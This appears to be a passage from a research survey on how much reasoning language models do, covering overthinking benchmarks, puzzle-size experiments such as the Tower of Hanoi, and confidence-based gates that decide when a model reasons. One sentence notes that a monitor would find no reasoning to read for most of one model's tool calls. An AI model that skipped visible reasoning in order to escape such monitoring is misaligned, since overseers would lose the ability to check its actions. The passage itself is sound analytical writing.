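With thinking, Qwen3-235B gained 36.6 points on the hard tasks and 1.4 on the easy ones, but its combined score fell. It averaged well over 1,000 tokens per easy question, so most of its correct answers to those questions received no credit. A higher token cut-off would have made the fall smaller, and the ranking of models that think at length depends a good deal on where the cut-off is set.

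The token counts are more informative than the ranking. Qwen3-235B used about 7 times as many tokens on the hard tasks as on the easy ones, and GPT-OSS-120B used about 32 times as many. GPT-OSS-120B came much closer to skipping reasoning where it wasn't needed.

The amount models wrote depended partly on superficial features of the question. Qwen3 models wrote about 42 more tokens for each irrelevant option the team added to a multiple-choice question. Models also wrote much more when the answer was a number, even for a simple fact such as how many time zones Russia has. The team suspects that training on mathematics has taught models to treat numbers as a sign of difficulty.

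Models can still reason at length in their visible replies when thinking is off. On the hard tasks, Qwen3-235B wrote about 1,500 tokens per question in this mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on a maths competition, Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens per problem and scored 24% in no-think mode, compared with 11,394 tokens and 63% in think mode. The benchmark therefore compares more reasoning with less. Its score on easy tasks counts only tokens inside the marked thinking block, so explanations outside the block don't lower the score.

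### Attempts to improve the balance

Aggarwal and colleagues then tried three kinds of remedy: a different prompt, a router that sends each question to thinking or non-thinking mode, and published methods for shortening reasoning.

| Change | Model | Thinking tokens, easy | Accuracy, hard (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt not to overthink | Three Qwen3 models | 1,493 → 1,147 | 43.1 → 42.0 | 26.3 → 34.0 |
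| Router | Four Qwen3 models | 1,544 → 876 | 45.9 → 41.7 | 24.3 → 46.9 |
| Merging two models' weights | Qwen3-8B | 1,588 → 1,024 | 47.7 → 46.5 | 24.3 → 38.2 |
| L1 (reward for length control) | Qwen3-8B | 1,588 → 867 | 47.7 → 34.6 | 24.3 → 28.5 |
| VeriThinker (training on checking answers) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,172 → 689 | 23.6 → 19.4 | 24.5 → 27.4 |
| AdaptThink (reinforcement learning) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,172 → 211 | 23.6 → 25.4 | 24.5 → 38.3 |

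Methods that shortened reasoning on the easy half usually lowered accuracy on the hard half. Five of the six combinations of model and method that the team tested lost accuracy there, by up to 13 points. The exception was AdaptThink, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to skip reasoning. But its gains depended on the subject, since it cut thinking tokens on easy questions by 82% overall and by 37% with the maths problems left out.

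The prompt had almost no downside, which suggests that some of the excess reasoning is a habit that an instruction can weaken. Adding "Let's think step by step" made these models write 10% more on easy questions and did not change their accuracy on hard ones.

The router gave the largest gain but fell well short of an ideal router, which would score 61.2 by always turning thinking off for the easy half and on for the hard half. The real router sent some hard questions to non-thinking mode, which usually gets them wrong, and sent enough easy questions to thinking mode that the easy half still averaged 876 tokens per question.

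### Models from 2026

Some newer models skip reasoning much more often. *CLASHarness* (2026) measures how often models act without reasoning first when they operate a computer. Claude Opus 5 wrote no reasoning before 95.3% of its tool calls at low effort and 76.3% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Terra almost never skipped reasoning at any setting. Many of the calls made without reasoning may be routine clicks that need no thought, but the counts don't show whether reasoning would have improved the ones that went wrong. A monitor watching Claude Opus 5 would have no reasoning to read for at least three-quarters of its calls.

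*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 125 spatial puzzles solved by clicking and dragging on a web page. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1% of them, while people solved 94.1%. Stronger models did a larger share of their reasoning on the hard puzzles than weaker models did, but they did not reason more overall. In models with downloadable weights, reasoning rarely corrected a mistaken early belief and tended instead to contain invented evidence for it.

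### Two meanings of underthinking

In OptimalThinkingBench, underthinking means reasoning too little for the task. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *SmartSwitch* (2025) instead use the word to mean abandoning a promising line of thought too soon and starting another, often with a word like "alternatively".

A response can be very long and still show underthinking in this second sense. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 lines of thought and 7,681 tokens before guessing wrongly. The first 411 tokens had set out an approach that could have worked. Wang and colleagues score this by the share of tokens that came after the first sound thought. If wrong response $i$ is $L_i$ tokens long and its first sound thought ends at token $s_i$, the average over $N$ wrong responses is

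$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{L_i - s_i}{L_i}.$$

The example scores (7,681 − 411)/7,681 ≈ 0.95. A response with no sound thought scores 0, because the model then seems to lack understanding rather than persistence.

On a 2024 maths competition, wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched thoughts 418% more often. To test whether this was simply because models try more things when they are stuck, the team had two other models judge whether each abandoned thought could have led to the correct answer. They judged that at least one could have in over 70% of wrong responses.

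That figure is probably too high. In the team's check, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of bad thoughts. If a response contained ten bad thoughts and the judges' errors were independent, the chance of at least one false approval would be 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%.

Intervening in the reasoning gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues lowered the probability of words like "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. QwQ's accuracy on the competition rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 73.8% to 74.8%. Some of the abandoned thoughts were evidently worth pursuing, but the models still failed on most of the problems they had gotten wrong before.

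### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Unneeded reasoning can also lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one, as it did on the TriviaQA quiz questions. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples, a model was asked who sang "Thank U, Next". It named Ariana Grande during its reasoning, then rejected that answer and gave Lady Gaga instead.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in five small models that reason about images. They cut each piece of reasoning at every line break and forced the model to answer at that point. On MathVista, a set of visual maths questions, VL-Rethinker scored 70.5% with no reasoning and 73.0% with its usual reasoning. It would have scored 84.9% if it had always stopped when it first gave the correct answer. The difference of 11.9 percentage points comes from questions where it reached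 the correct answer and then lost it.

Nobody could achieve the 84.9% in practice, since finding the right stopping point requires knowing the answer. Testing many points also gives a model many chances to guess correctly. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main explanation, because models lost correct answers more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. Existing early-stopping methods cut the redundant reasoning by up to half but did not reduce these losses.

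*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) finds a similar pattern in six text models, which generated between 41.1% and 74.4% of their thinking tokens after accuracy had peaked. Accuracy then fell by 1.8 points on competition maths and 17.0 points on graduate-level science questions.

There is weaker evidence that raising the effort setting does harm. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) lists seven cases in which a model was run at a higher setting. Accuracy rose in five and fell in two, by 0.5 points for GPT-5.2 on coding problems and 1.7 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 198 science questions. The second drop amounts to about three questions, so chance could explain it. It is safer to conclude that raising the setting brings diminishing returns than that it does harm.

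The largest reported drop in accuracy is on HiToM, a test of reasoning about beliefs. In its stories, people move objects and leave the room. The questions then nest beliefs up to four levels deep, such as where one person thinks another thinks an object is. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, o3's accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. On two simpler tests of social reasoning, effort made almost no difference.

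A limit on output length may explain part of this. The experiments capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly the length such a cap would allow. Some of those errors may therefore be unfinished answers. If the cap also applied to o3, its responses would have reached it more often at higher effort.

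Removing the answer options raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1% on the same questions. With the options present, models tended to try to justify each one instead of following the story. Removing them could also have helped by shortening the responses, since irrelevant options lengthened reasoning in OptimalThinkingBench too.

Turning thinking off altogether would not have solved the problem. On the 240 or so most deeply nested questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right both with and without thinking, 49 only with it and 39 only without it. It scored about 45% with thinking and 40% without, but could have reached 61% by choosing the better mode for each question.

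## Puzzles that grow harder step by step

Benchmarks like OptimalThinkingBench compare different questions, so a model may write more on one than another for reasons unrelated to how much work each requires. A puzzle that comes in many sizes avoids much of this problem because its rules stay the same as the number of steps rises. Researchers can then track how the length of the reasoning changes.

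The best-known experiment of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which Apple released that June. It found that reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size where they stopped finding solutions.

### Four puzzles and three ranges of difficulty

In the Tower of Hanoi, $n$ discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, all the others must be out of the way, and afterwards they must go back on top. Solving $n$ discs therefore means solving $n-1$ discs twice, plus one move:

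$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

That makes 1,023 moves for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen.

The other three puzzles grow more slowly. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves with $n$ checkers of each colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

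Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move. It accepted solutions longer than the minimum but failed any attempt with an illegal move.

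On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. The accuracy of the candidate solutions in Claude's reasoning on the Tower of Hanoi varied across the same three ranges. With up to four discs, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. With five to seven, later candidates were somewhat more likely to be correct. With eight or more, almost no candidates were correct.

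Reasoning length fell most steeply in o3-mini and least steeply in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fall mostly began well below the token limit, so the models could have reasoned for longer.

### What the objections explain

The collapse in accuracy and the fall in effort are separate claims, so an objection can refute one without affecting the other. Most of the well-known objections appear in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, according to Lawsen.

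One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, which gives the following token budget.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to list them | Left for reasoning, out of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 63,690 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 61,450 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 53,770 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 23,050 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | none |

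A full answer for thirteen or more discs wouldn't fit within the models' output limit, and Apple's revised paper leaves those sizes out. But accuracy collapsed at around eight discs, where the answer fits easily. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". With eight discs, though, models usually failed by making an illegal move, the first typically around the 40th or 50th of 255, rather than by stopping early.

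The limit could explain some of the fall in effort at eleven or twelve discs, because a model that lists every move has less room to reason first. It can't explain a fall that begins near eight discs. Shojaee and colleagues also saw the fall in most pairings of model and puzzle, and the other puzzles have much shorter answers.

The objection about River Crossing is correct. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, and the original paper counted those attempts as failures. Apple has since dropped those sizes, and reports that most models already fail with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. The impossible sizes are also no use for judging effort, since a short response to an impossible puzzle may be the right one. The finding about effort still holds because it doesn't depend on River Crossing.

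Lawsen also objects to scoring models on full lists of moves, because small errors compound. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999, an answer of 10,000 tokens will be fully correct less than 37% of the time. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, they nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials.

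The program shows that the models know the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they can carry it out. Even when Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, accuracy on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it.

Compounding errors also don't fully explain the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs. If it got each move right with probability 0.997, it would solve the five-disc puzzle 91% of the time (0.997³¹) and the eight-disc puzzle 46% of the time (0.997²⁵⁵). Its actual accuracy with eight discs was near zero, so its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle. Scoring can affect the measured accuracy but not the number of tokens a model writes.

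### Replications

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output limit directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Each request started from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently once there were about eight discs. Tokens per request rose with the number of discs while the model could solve the puzzle, then dropped.

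That drop is good evidence against the output limit as the explanation, but when an attempt fails early, only its early requests enter the average. If early requests take less reasoning than later ones, the average would fall even if the model never cut its effort on any given request.

In a second set-up, two copies of the model took turns and could see each other's moves. They did worse, struggling from four discs onwards, but token use stayed high. In most of these attempts, the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

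Their results on River Crossing are more favourable to the models, and reasoning length followed the puzzle's difficulty rather than its size. They used only solvable versions. Gemini wrote the most, and failed the most, with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. With a hundred pairs and a boat that holds four, it succeeded reliably and wrote much less. The larger puzzle is easy because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings but almost no planning.

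*BeyondBench* (2025) also reports a collapse in accuracy. Most models with downloadable weights handle three to five discs well but fail completely with six or more.

### Newer models

Newer models can reason at greater length when a problem grows, as long as they can still solve it. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on tasks that need written steps, and its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the input. On tasks that models can do without reasoning, such as finding the largest item in a list, longer inputs didn't produce longer reasoning.

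The best data on the edge of models' ability come from *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026). They tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, each at four levels of difficulty with five puzzles per level. The table leaves out the second-easiest level.

| Model | Trivial: solved (%) | Tokens | Normal: solved (%) | Tokens | Hard: solved (%) | Tokens |
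|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 4,154 | 58.1 | 17,274 | 5.7 | 19,862 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5 | 10,257 | 21.0 | 23,104 | 0.0 | 23,609 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1 | 7,695 | 44.8 | 27,038 | 0.0 | 36,787 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77.1 | 10,602 | 41.0 | 43,751 | 1.0 | 61,307 |

Judging by these averages, no model shortened its reasoning as it began to fail. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reasoned for longer. It averaged exactly 65,536 tokens on five of the hard puzzles, which is almost certainly the token limit.

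GPT-5's averages, however, combine increases on some puzzles with decreases on others. From normal to hard, it wrote less on 10 of the 21 puzzles. It solved none of those ten at the hard level, but it also solved none of eight others on which it wrote more. On Keen, an arithmetic puzzle, its reasoning nearly tripled, from 13,840 tokens to 40,030. On Magnets, it fell from 14,494 to 3,365.

GPT-5 used 3,697 tokens on the trivial version of Magnets and solved it every time. A reader couldn't tell from the length of the reasoning alone whether a puzzle was trivial for GPT-5 or one it never solved.

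Results on unsolved mathematics are similarly mixed. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) sorted 113 problems into four levels, from already solved to potential breakthroughs. Between the lowest and highest levels, the average failed attempt shrank from 79,100 to 54,800 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi K2.6, it grew slightly, from 60,900 to 64,100. This is weaker evidence than results from puzzles with adjustable size, because the problems differ in more than difficulty and the team assigned the levels by judgment.

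The team's simplest interpretation is that models abandon each line of reasoning sooner on harder problems. Words that mark a change of approach became more frequent, rising in DeepSeek V4 Pro from 1.16 to 1.81 per thousand tokens. Given the average length of its responses, that is roughly 73 changes per problem at the lowest difficulty level and 99 at the highest. The model wrote less but tried more approaches, so a falling token count needn't mean that it stopped searching.

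### Long reasoning on questions that models rarely solve

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found less sign of a fall in token use. It has 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science, and covers 37 combinations of model and effort setting. Across nine settings of OpenAI models, token use generally rose as the pass rate fell, and it varied widely and was often large on questions the models rarely solved. The reasoning of Google's Gemini models instead stayed about the same length over most of the benchmark, then jumped to the limit on the hardest questions.

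Du and colleagues' choice of questions affects this comparison. They kept questions that a reference group of models answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time, then picked those where the models differed most in token use. The lower cut-off removes most of the questions that were too hard for the models, which is where Apple saw effort fall. Selecting for differences in token use also favours questions that at least some models answer at great length. OckBench therefore mainly covers the range where Apple, too, found effort rising.

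It does show clearly that long reasoning can be a sign of low ability. Qwen3.5-9B answered 21.5% of the questions correctly and averaged 116,200 tokens. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B answered 67.5% correctly with 26,200. Per correct answer, the small model used about 540,000 tokens and the large one about 39,000. The benchmark's score subtracts a penalty for length from the percentage correct. With an average of $T$ tokens it is

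$$S = \text{accuracy} - 10 \ln\left(\frac{T}{10{,}000} + 1\right),$$

which gives the large model 54.6 and the small one about −3.9.

### A test where complexity is known exactly

Nobody can say exactly how much reasoning an OckBench question requires. Palod and colleagues avoided this problem in *Performative Thinking?*, the experiment mentioned earlier, by training transformers to reproduce A* searches on mazes. The number of steps A* needs on a maze is an exact measure of how long the model's reasoning should be.

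The team trained a model of about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes, generated by a single method on a 30-by-30 grid. On new mazes from that method, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its reasoning correlated reasonably well with the true number of steps. On mazes generated by other methods, the correlation weakened or disappeared. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a companion paper, reports a correlation of 0.02 for mazes of an unfamiliar type.

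The model solved 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it kept generating text until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it requires.

This conclusion is well supported for the small model but harder to extend to models like DeepSeek-R1. The small model learned only to imitate search records, whereas reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Large models have also been trained on far more varied problems. Still, the experiment shows that reasoning length can closely track complexity on familiar problems and fail to do so on unfamiliar ones.

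### Why effort might fall

A model might stop reasoning when continuing would have helped, which is usually called giving up. Researchers can test for this by making the model continue, for instance by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning, and checking whether accuracy recovers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports milder interventions on puzzles about rearranging items in a list. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, and training on examples of ideal length raised it by 0.9. The models don't seem to have had much unused ability on those puzzles. But a model can lack the ability to solve a puzzle and still stop early for some other reason, so this doesn't settle why reasoning gets shorter.

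Another possibility is that the model shortens its reasoning because its activations contain an estimate that it will fail. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues favour this explanation, but their argument is circular. They infer from the drop in tokens that the model recognised the task as hopeless, then use that recognition to explain the drop. They also take the paired models' high token use as a sign that those models judged the puzzle solvable. A simpler explanation is that each model's turn prompted the other to write more.

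While attempting one of the unsolved mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail" in its reasoning and submitted a guess. It wrote this after many failed attempts, so the remark may describe the model's situation without being the reason it stopped.

A probe would give better evidence. If it could predict failure from the model's activations before the reasoning began, researchers could check whether its predictions also explained which puzzles of the same size got short reasoning. River Crossing allows another test. Six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but they can easily cross in one that holds four. A model that recognised when reasoning was futile would stop early only with the smaller boat, and ideally would say that the puzzle had no solution.

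Unfamiliarity is a third possible explanation. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They use this to explain the model's errors, not the length of its reasoning. The maze experiment does link familiarity to length, but its unfamiliar problems often produced reasoning that was far too long. Unfamiliarity alone could therefore explain why length stops tracking complexity, but not why it falls. Researchers could test this by disguising a familiar puzzle with new names and objects. The number of moves would stay the same, so any change in reasoning length would come from the disguise.

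The model may also stop because it mistakes a wrong solution for a correct one. In failed attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on a wrong answer early. Its token count would look the same as if it had stopped because it judged the puzzle too hard. Asking models how likely their answers were to be correct would help distinguish the two cases, since a model should report high confidence if it mistook its answer for a correct one and low confidence if it gave up.

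GPT-5's results make it unlikely that one explanation covers every case. The model failed completely on the hard versions of both Magnets and Keen, but cut its reasoning by three-quarters on one and nearly tripled it on the other. Failure alone therefore can't explain why the reasoning gets shorter, and some difference between the two puzzles must also matter.

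## Letting a model's own confidence decide whether it reasons

The length of a model's reasoning is only indirect evidence of what the model knows about a question. Researchers can get more direct evidence by having the model answer without reasoning, measuring its confidence in that answer, and checking whether low confidence identifies the questions that need reasoning. If it does, developers can have the model reason only when its confidence is low. Lewis-Lim and colleagues call this method confidence-gated CoT. They compared four measures of confidence that require no extra training.

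### The rule and the four measures

The model first answers a question $x$ directly, and the answer gets a confidence score $s(x)$. If the score is below a threshold $\tau$, the model starts again with reasoning switched on. Otherwise the direct answer stands:

$$\text{gate}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reason, then answer} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \\ \text{keep the direct answer} & \text{if } s(x) \geq \tau \end{cases}$$

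Raising the threshold sends more questions to reasoning.

Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were according to the model's own predictions. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

A one-token answer with probability 0.8 has a perplexity of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a perplexity of about 1.67. Higher perplexity means lower confidence, so the gate has to reverse the scale.

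The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the model's most likely and second most likely predictions. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40, the margin is 0.15. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.05, the margin is 0.50, although the perplexity of a one-token answer would be the same in both cases.

For P(True), the researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability of "A". This takes a second forward pass.

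For stated confidence, the prompt tells the model to give only its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is correct. Only this measure relies on what the model writes about its confidence; the other three use token probabilities, which a program has to read.

### What the gates saved

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 multiple-choice and short-answer questions from seven datasets. The datasets covered common sense, general knowledge, grade-school maths, graduate-level science, law-school admission tests and reasoning about stories.

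They compared each gate with the oracle, which reasons exactly when the direct answer is wrong, and with a gate that chooses questions at random. The random gate's expected accuracy is easy to calculate. If it skips reasoning on a share $u$ of questions, it loses

$$u \times (\text{accuracy with reasoning} - \text{accuracy without}).$$

In practice, a developer has to set the threshold before seeing most of the questions. To imitate this, the team used a random 10% of the questions to find the threshold that used the least reasoning while keeping accuracy within one point of always reasoning, then applied it to the rest. They repeated this 100 times. For each model, the table shows the measure that let it skip the most reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the team's figures.

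| Model | Accuracy, direct → reasoning (%) | Measure | Accuracy lost (points) | Questions without reasoning (%) | Tokens saved (%) | Random gate: questions skipped for the same loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1 → 79.9 | Margin | 0.8 | 31.9 | 13 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8 → 83.8 | P(True) | 1.0 | 26.2 | 19 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 79.1 | P(True) | 0.7 | 9.2 | 7 | 3 |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues report 25–30% less use of reasoning at about the same accuracy, which holds for the two better models. The comparison with the random gate shows that a model's confidence helps predict which questions need reasoning. With GPT-OSS-20B, the margin gate skipped reasoning on 32% of questions, and a random gate would lose as much accuracy by skipping it on 3%.

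The token savings are smaller because the gates tend to skip questions on which the model would have written little. Skipping a question saved GPT-OSS-20B about 204 tokens, while its reasoning averaged 483 tokens per question. Evidently, the length of the model's reasoning already reflected some of the same information as its confidence.

No confidence measure worked best for every model. For GPT-OSS-20B, margin and perplexity beat the random gate at every level of reasoning use. For Qwen3-32B, the scores on these two measures were so close together that they separated few right answers from wrong ones, and in the realistic test both gates triggered reasoning on every question. P(True) worked best for Qwen3-32B but often did worse than random for GPT-OSS-20B. For Qwen3-8B, no measure consistently beat the random gate. A developer would therefore have to test the measures again on each new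 model, using questions with known answers.

Stated confidence performed poorly, often worse than random choice for GPT-OSS-20B. In the realistic test, it let none of the three models skip reasoning on more than about 1% of questions. GPT-OSS-20B's token probabilities contained useful information about its accuracy that its stated confidence did not. The prompt required an immediate number, and a model might state its confidence more accurately after some reasoning. But a gate that needs reasoning to decide whether to reason would save much less computation.

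### The distance from the oracle

The oracle scored 4 to 5 points higher than always reasoning, and used reasoning on only 46% of questions for GPT-OSS-20B, 32% for Qwen3-32B and 42% for Qwen3-8B. Real gates did worse than the oracle mainly because they used reasoning too often. On 44.4% of all questions, the gate for Qwen3-32B used reasoning even though the direct answer was already right. It correctly skipped reasoning on 23.5%, and skipped reasoning that would have fixed the answer on only 1.3%.

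That imbalance partly reflects the one-point limit on lost accuracy, which forces the gate to err toward reasoning. In one example, the model had to choose where to put a glass after drinking from it, with options including a cabinet and a dishwasher. It chose the dishwasher, but P(True) was only 0.59, so the gate switched on reasoning, and the model gave the same answer.

No confidence measure could fully close the gap with the oracle. A model that guesses blindly among four options will be right a quarter of the time. The oracle keeps those lucky answers, but the model's confidence can't distinguish them from the unlucky ones.

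Gating helped least on grade-school maths and graduate-level science, for different reasons. On GSM8K, the maths set, direct answers were so often wrong that there was little reasoning to skip. If a model can answer only 30 of 100 problems directly, even a perfect gate can skip reasoning on only those 30. On GPQA, the science set, the oracle could skip a good deal of reasoning, but the models' confidence didn't separate right direct answers from wrong ones well enough for a confidence-based gate to do the same.

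Neither problem was as severe on questions of common sense and general knowledge. On StrategyQA (a set of yes-or-no questions) and MMLU, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B could match the accuracy of always reasoning with 30–50% fewer tokens. But the confidence thresholds behind these savings came from the full set of scores, which a developer wouldn't have in advance.

### Signals available before the model writes anything

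A confidence gate can score a direct answer only after the model has produced one. Two methods presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead use the model's activations after it has read the question but before it writes anything.

In *Adaptive Thinking*, Li, Hou and colleagues introduce Sonata, which sets a model's reasoning budget by predicting its self-consistency. Self-consistency is how much the model's answers agree when it reasons through the same question several times. They found that questions with low agreement need longer reasoning to reach a correct answer. Sampling many attempts would use far more compute than it saved, so they trained a small add-on network to predict the agreement from the model's last layer.

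Sonata cut thinking tokens by 20–60% at the same accuracy, on four models from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-235B and on tests of maths, science and coding. On Apple's research website, Li and colleagues report 20–80% for a partly different set of models and tests. However, a method based on agreement between a model's answers would give a small thinking budget to a question on which the model makes the same mistake every time.

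The other method, *DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), trains a small probe on the last layer's activations to label each question Easy, Normal or Hard. On Easy questions, the model gets a ready-made opening thought ("This looks straightforward…") and 40% of the maximum length. Normal questions get the full length. Hard questions get half, because Liu and colleagues expect the model to fail on most of them however long it reasons.

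Compared with treating every question as Normal, DiffAdapt used 22.4% fewer tokens with Qwen3-4B, 9.7% fewer with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 10.1% fewer with ThinkPrune-7B, a model already trained to reason briefly. Accuracy was similar or better. The probe was trained only on maths problems, but the method also helped on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge exam. With the full token budget, it raised the distilled 7B model's accuracy from 30.7% to 36.5%.

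The probe may not account for all of this. The three classes also use different prompts and different amounts of randomness in picking tokens, which could help on their own. Comparing the probe with random assignment to the three classes, in the same proportions, would isolate its contribution, as the random gate does for Lewis-Lim and colleagues' measures.

Liu and colleagues also estimated what an ideal choice of class would achieve by running Qwen3-4B in all three ways and keeping the correct answer that used the fewest tokens. On GPQA this scored 70.2%, compared with 50.5% for the best single class, and used a third as many tokens. Much of the gain could be luck, because a question counts as correct if any of the three attempts is right, and three random guesses among four options would include the right one 58% of the time.

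The same analysis found that 82.3% of questions were best treated as Easy, but this is weak evidence of over-reasoning because the figure includes questions that Qwen3-4B couldn't answer at all. When all three attempts failed, the rule picked the one that used the fewest tokens, which was usually the Easy one.

### High uncertainty on easy problems

DiffAdapt's classes come from an odd pattern in how predictable a model's reasoning is. Liu and colleagues gave models maths problems that GPT-4o had rated from 1 to 10 for difficulty, with 300 problems at each level and ten attempts at each problem. At every token, they calculated the entropy of the model's predictions,

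$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j},$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of the $j$-th token in the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and grows as the probability spreads over more options. They then averaged it over the whole response.

Average entropy was high on easy problems, fell by 22–25% on problems of medium difficulty, and rose again on hard ones, although one would expect it to rise with difficulty. The models usually got the easy problems right, so frequent errors don't explain the high entropy there. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model is exploring solution paths it doesn't need.

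A less dramatic explanation is that entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which may have nothing to do with uncertainty about the answer. A model that is equally likely to continue with "so" or "therefore" has the same entropy at that point (0.69) as one equally likely to answer 14 or 25. An easy problem may allow many equally good ways to phrase or check a solution, while a medium one may involve long stretches of algebra in which each symbol follows from the last. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

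Under either explanation, a rule that gave more reasoning to high-entropy responses would use extra tokens on problems the model already solves. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using both entropy and accuracy to label the probe's training data. For Qwen3-4B, a problem is Normal if at least 88% of attempts succeed and average entropy is at most 0.32. It is Hard if fewer than 65% succeed, and Easy otherwise. With ten attempts, Normal requires at least nine successes, and Hard means six or fewer. A problem the model solves every time is still labeled Easy if its average entropy is above 0.32.

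Lewis-Lim and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty because they measure perplexity only over a short direct answer. There are few ways to phrase "14", so uncertainty about the tokens is mostly uncertainty about the answer.

### Knowing an answer is wrong and knowing that reasoning would fix it

All these signals concern whether the model is likely to be wrong or how hard it finds the question, but the value of reasoning also depends on whether it would help. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' oracle does not account for this, like the chooser in the earlier example that reasoned on 30 of the 100 questions when only 18 benefited. For Qwen3-32B, reasoning failed to fix the answer in over a third of the cases where the oracle used it.

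Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, measured the two kinds of knowledge separately. They paused models after every 256 tokens of reasoning on maths problems and made them answer immediately. From each pause, they looked at four continuations of 256 more tokens, each followed by an answer. Comparing the immediate answers with the later ones shows what the extra reasoning changed.

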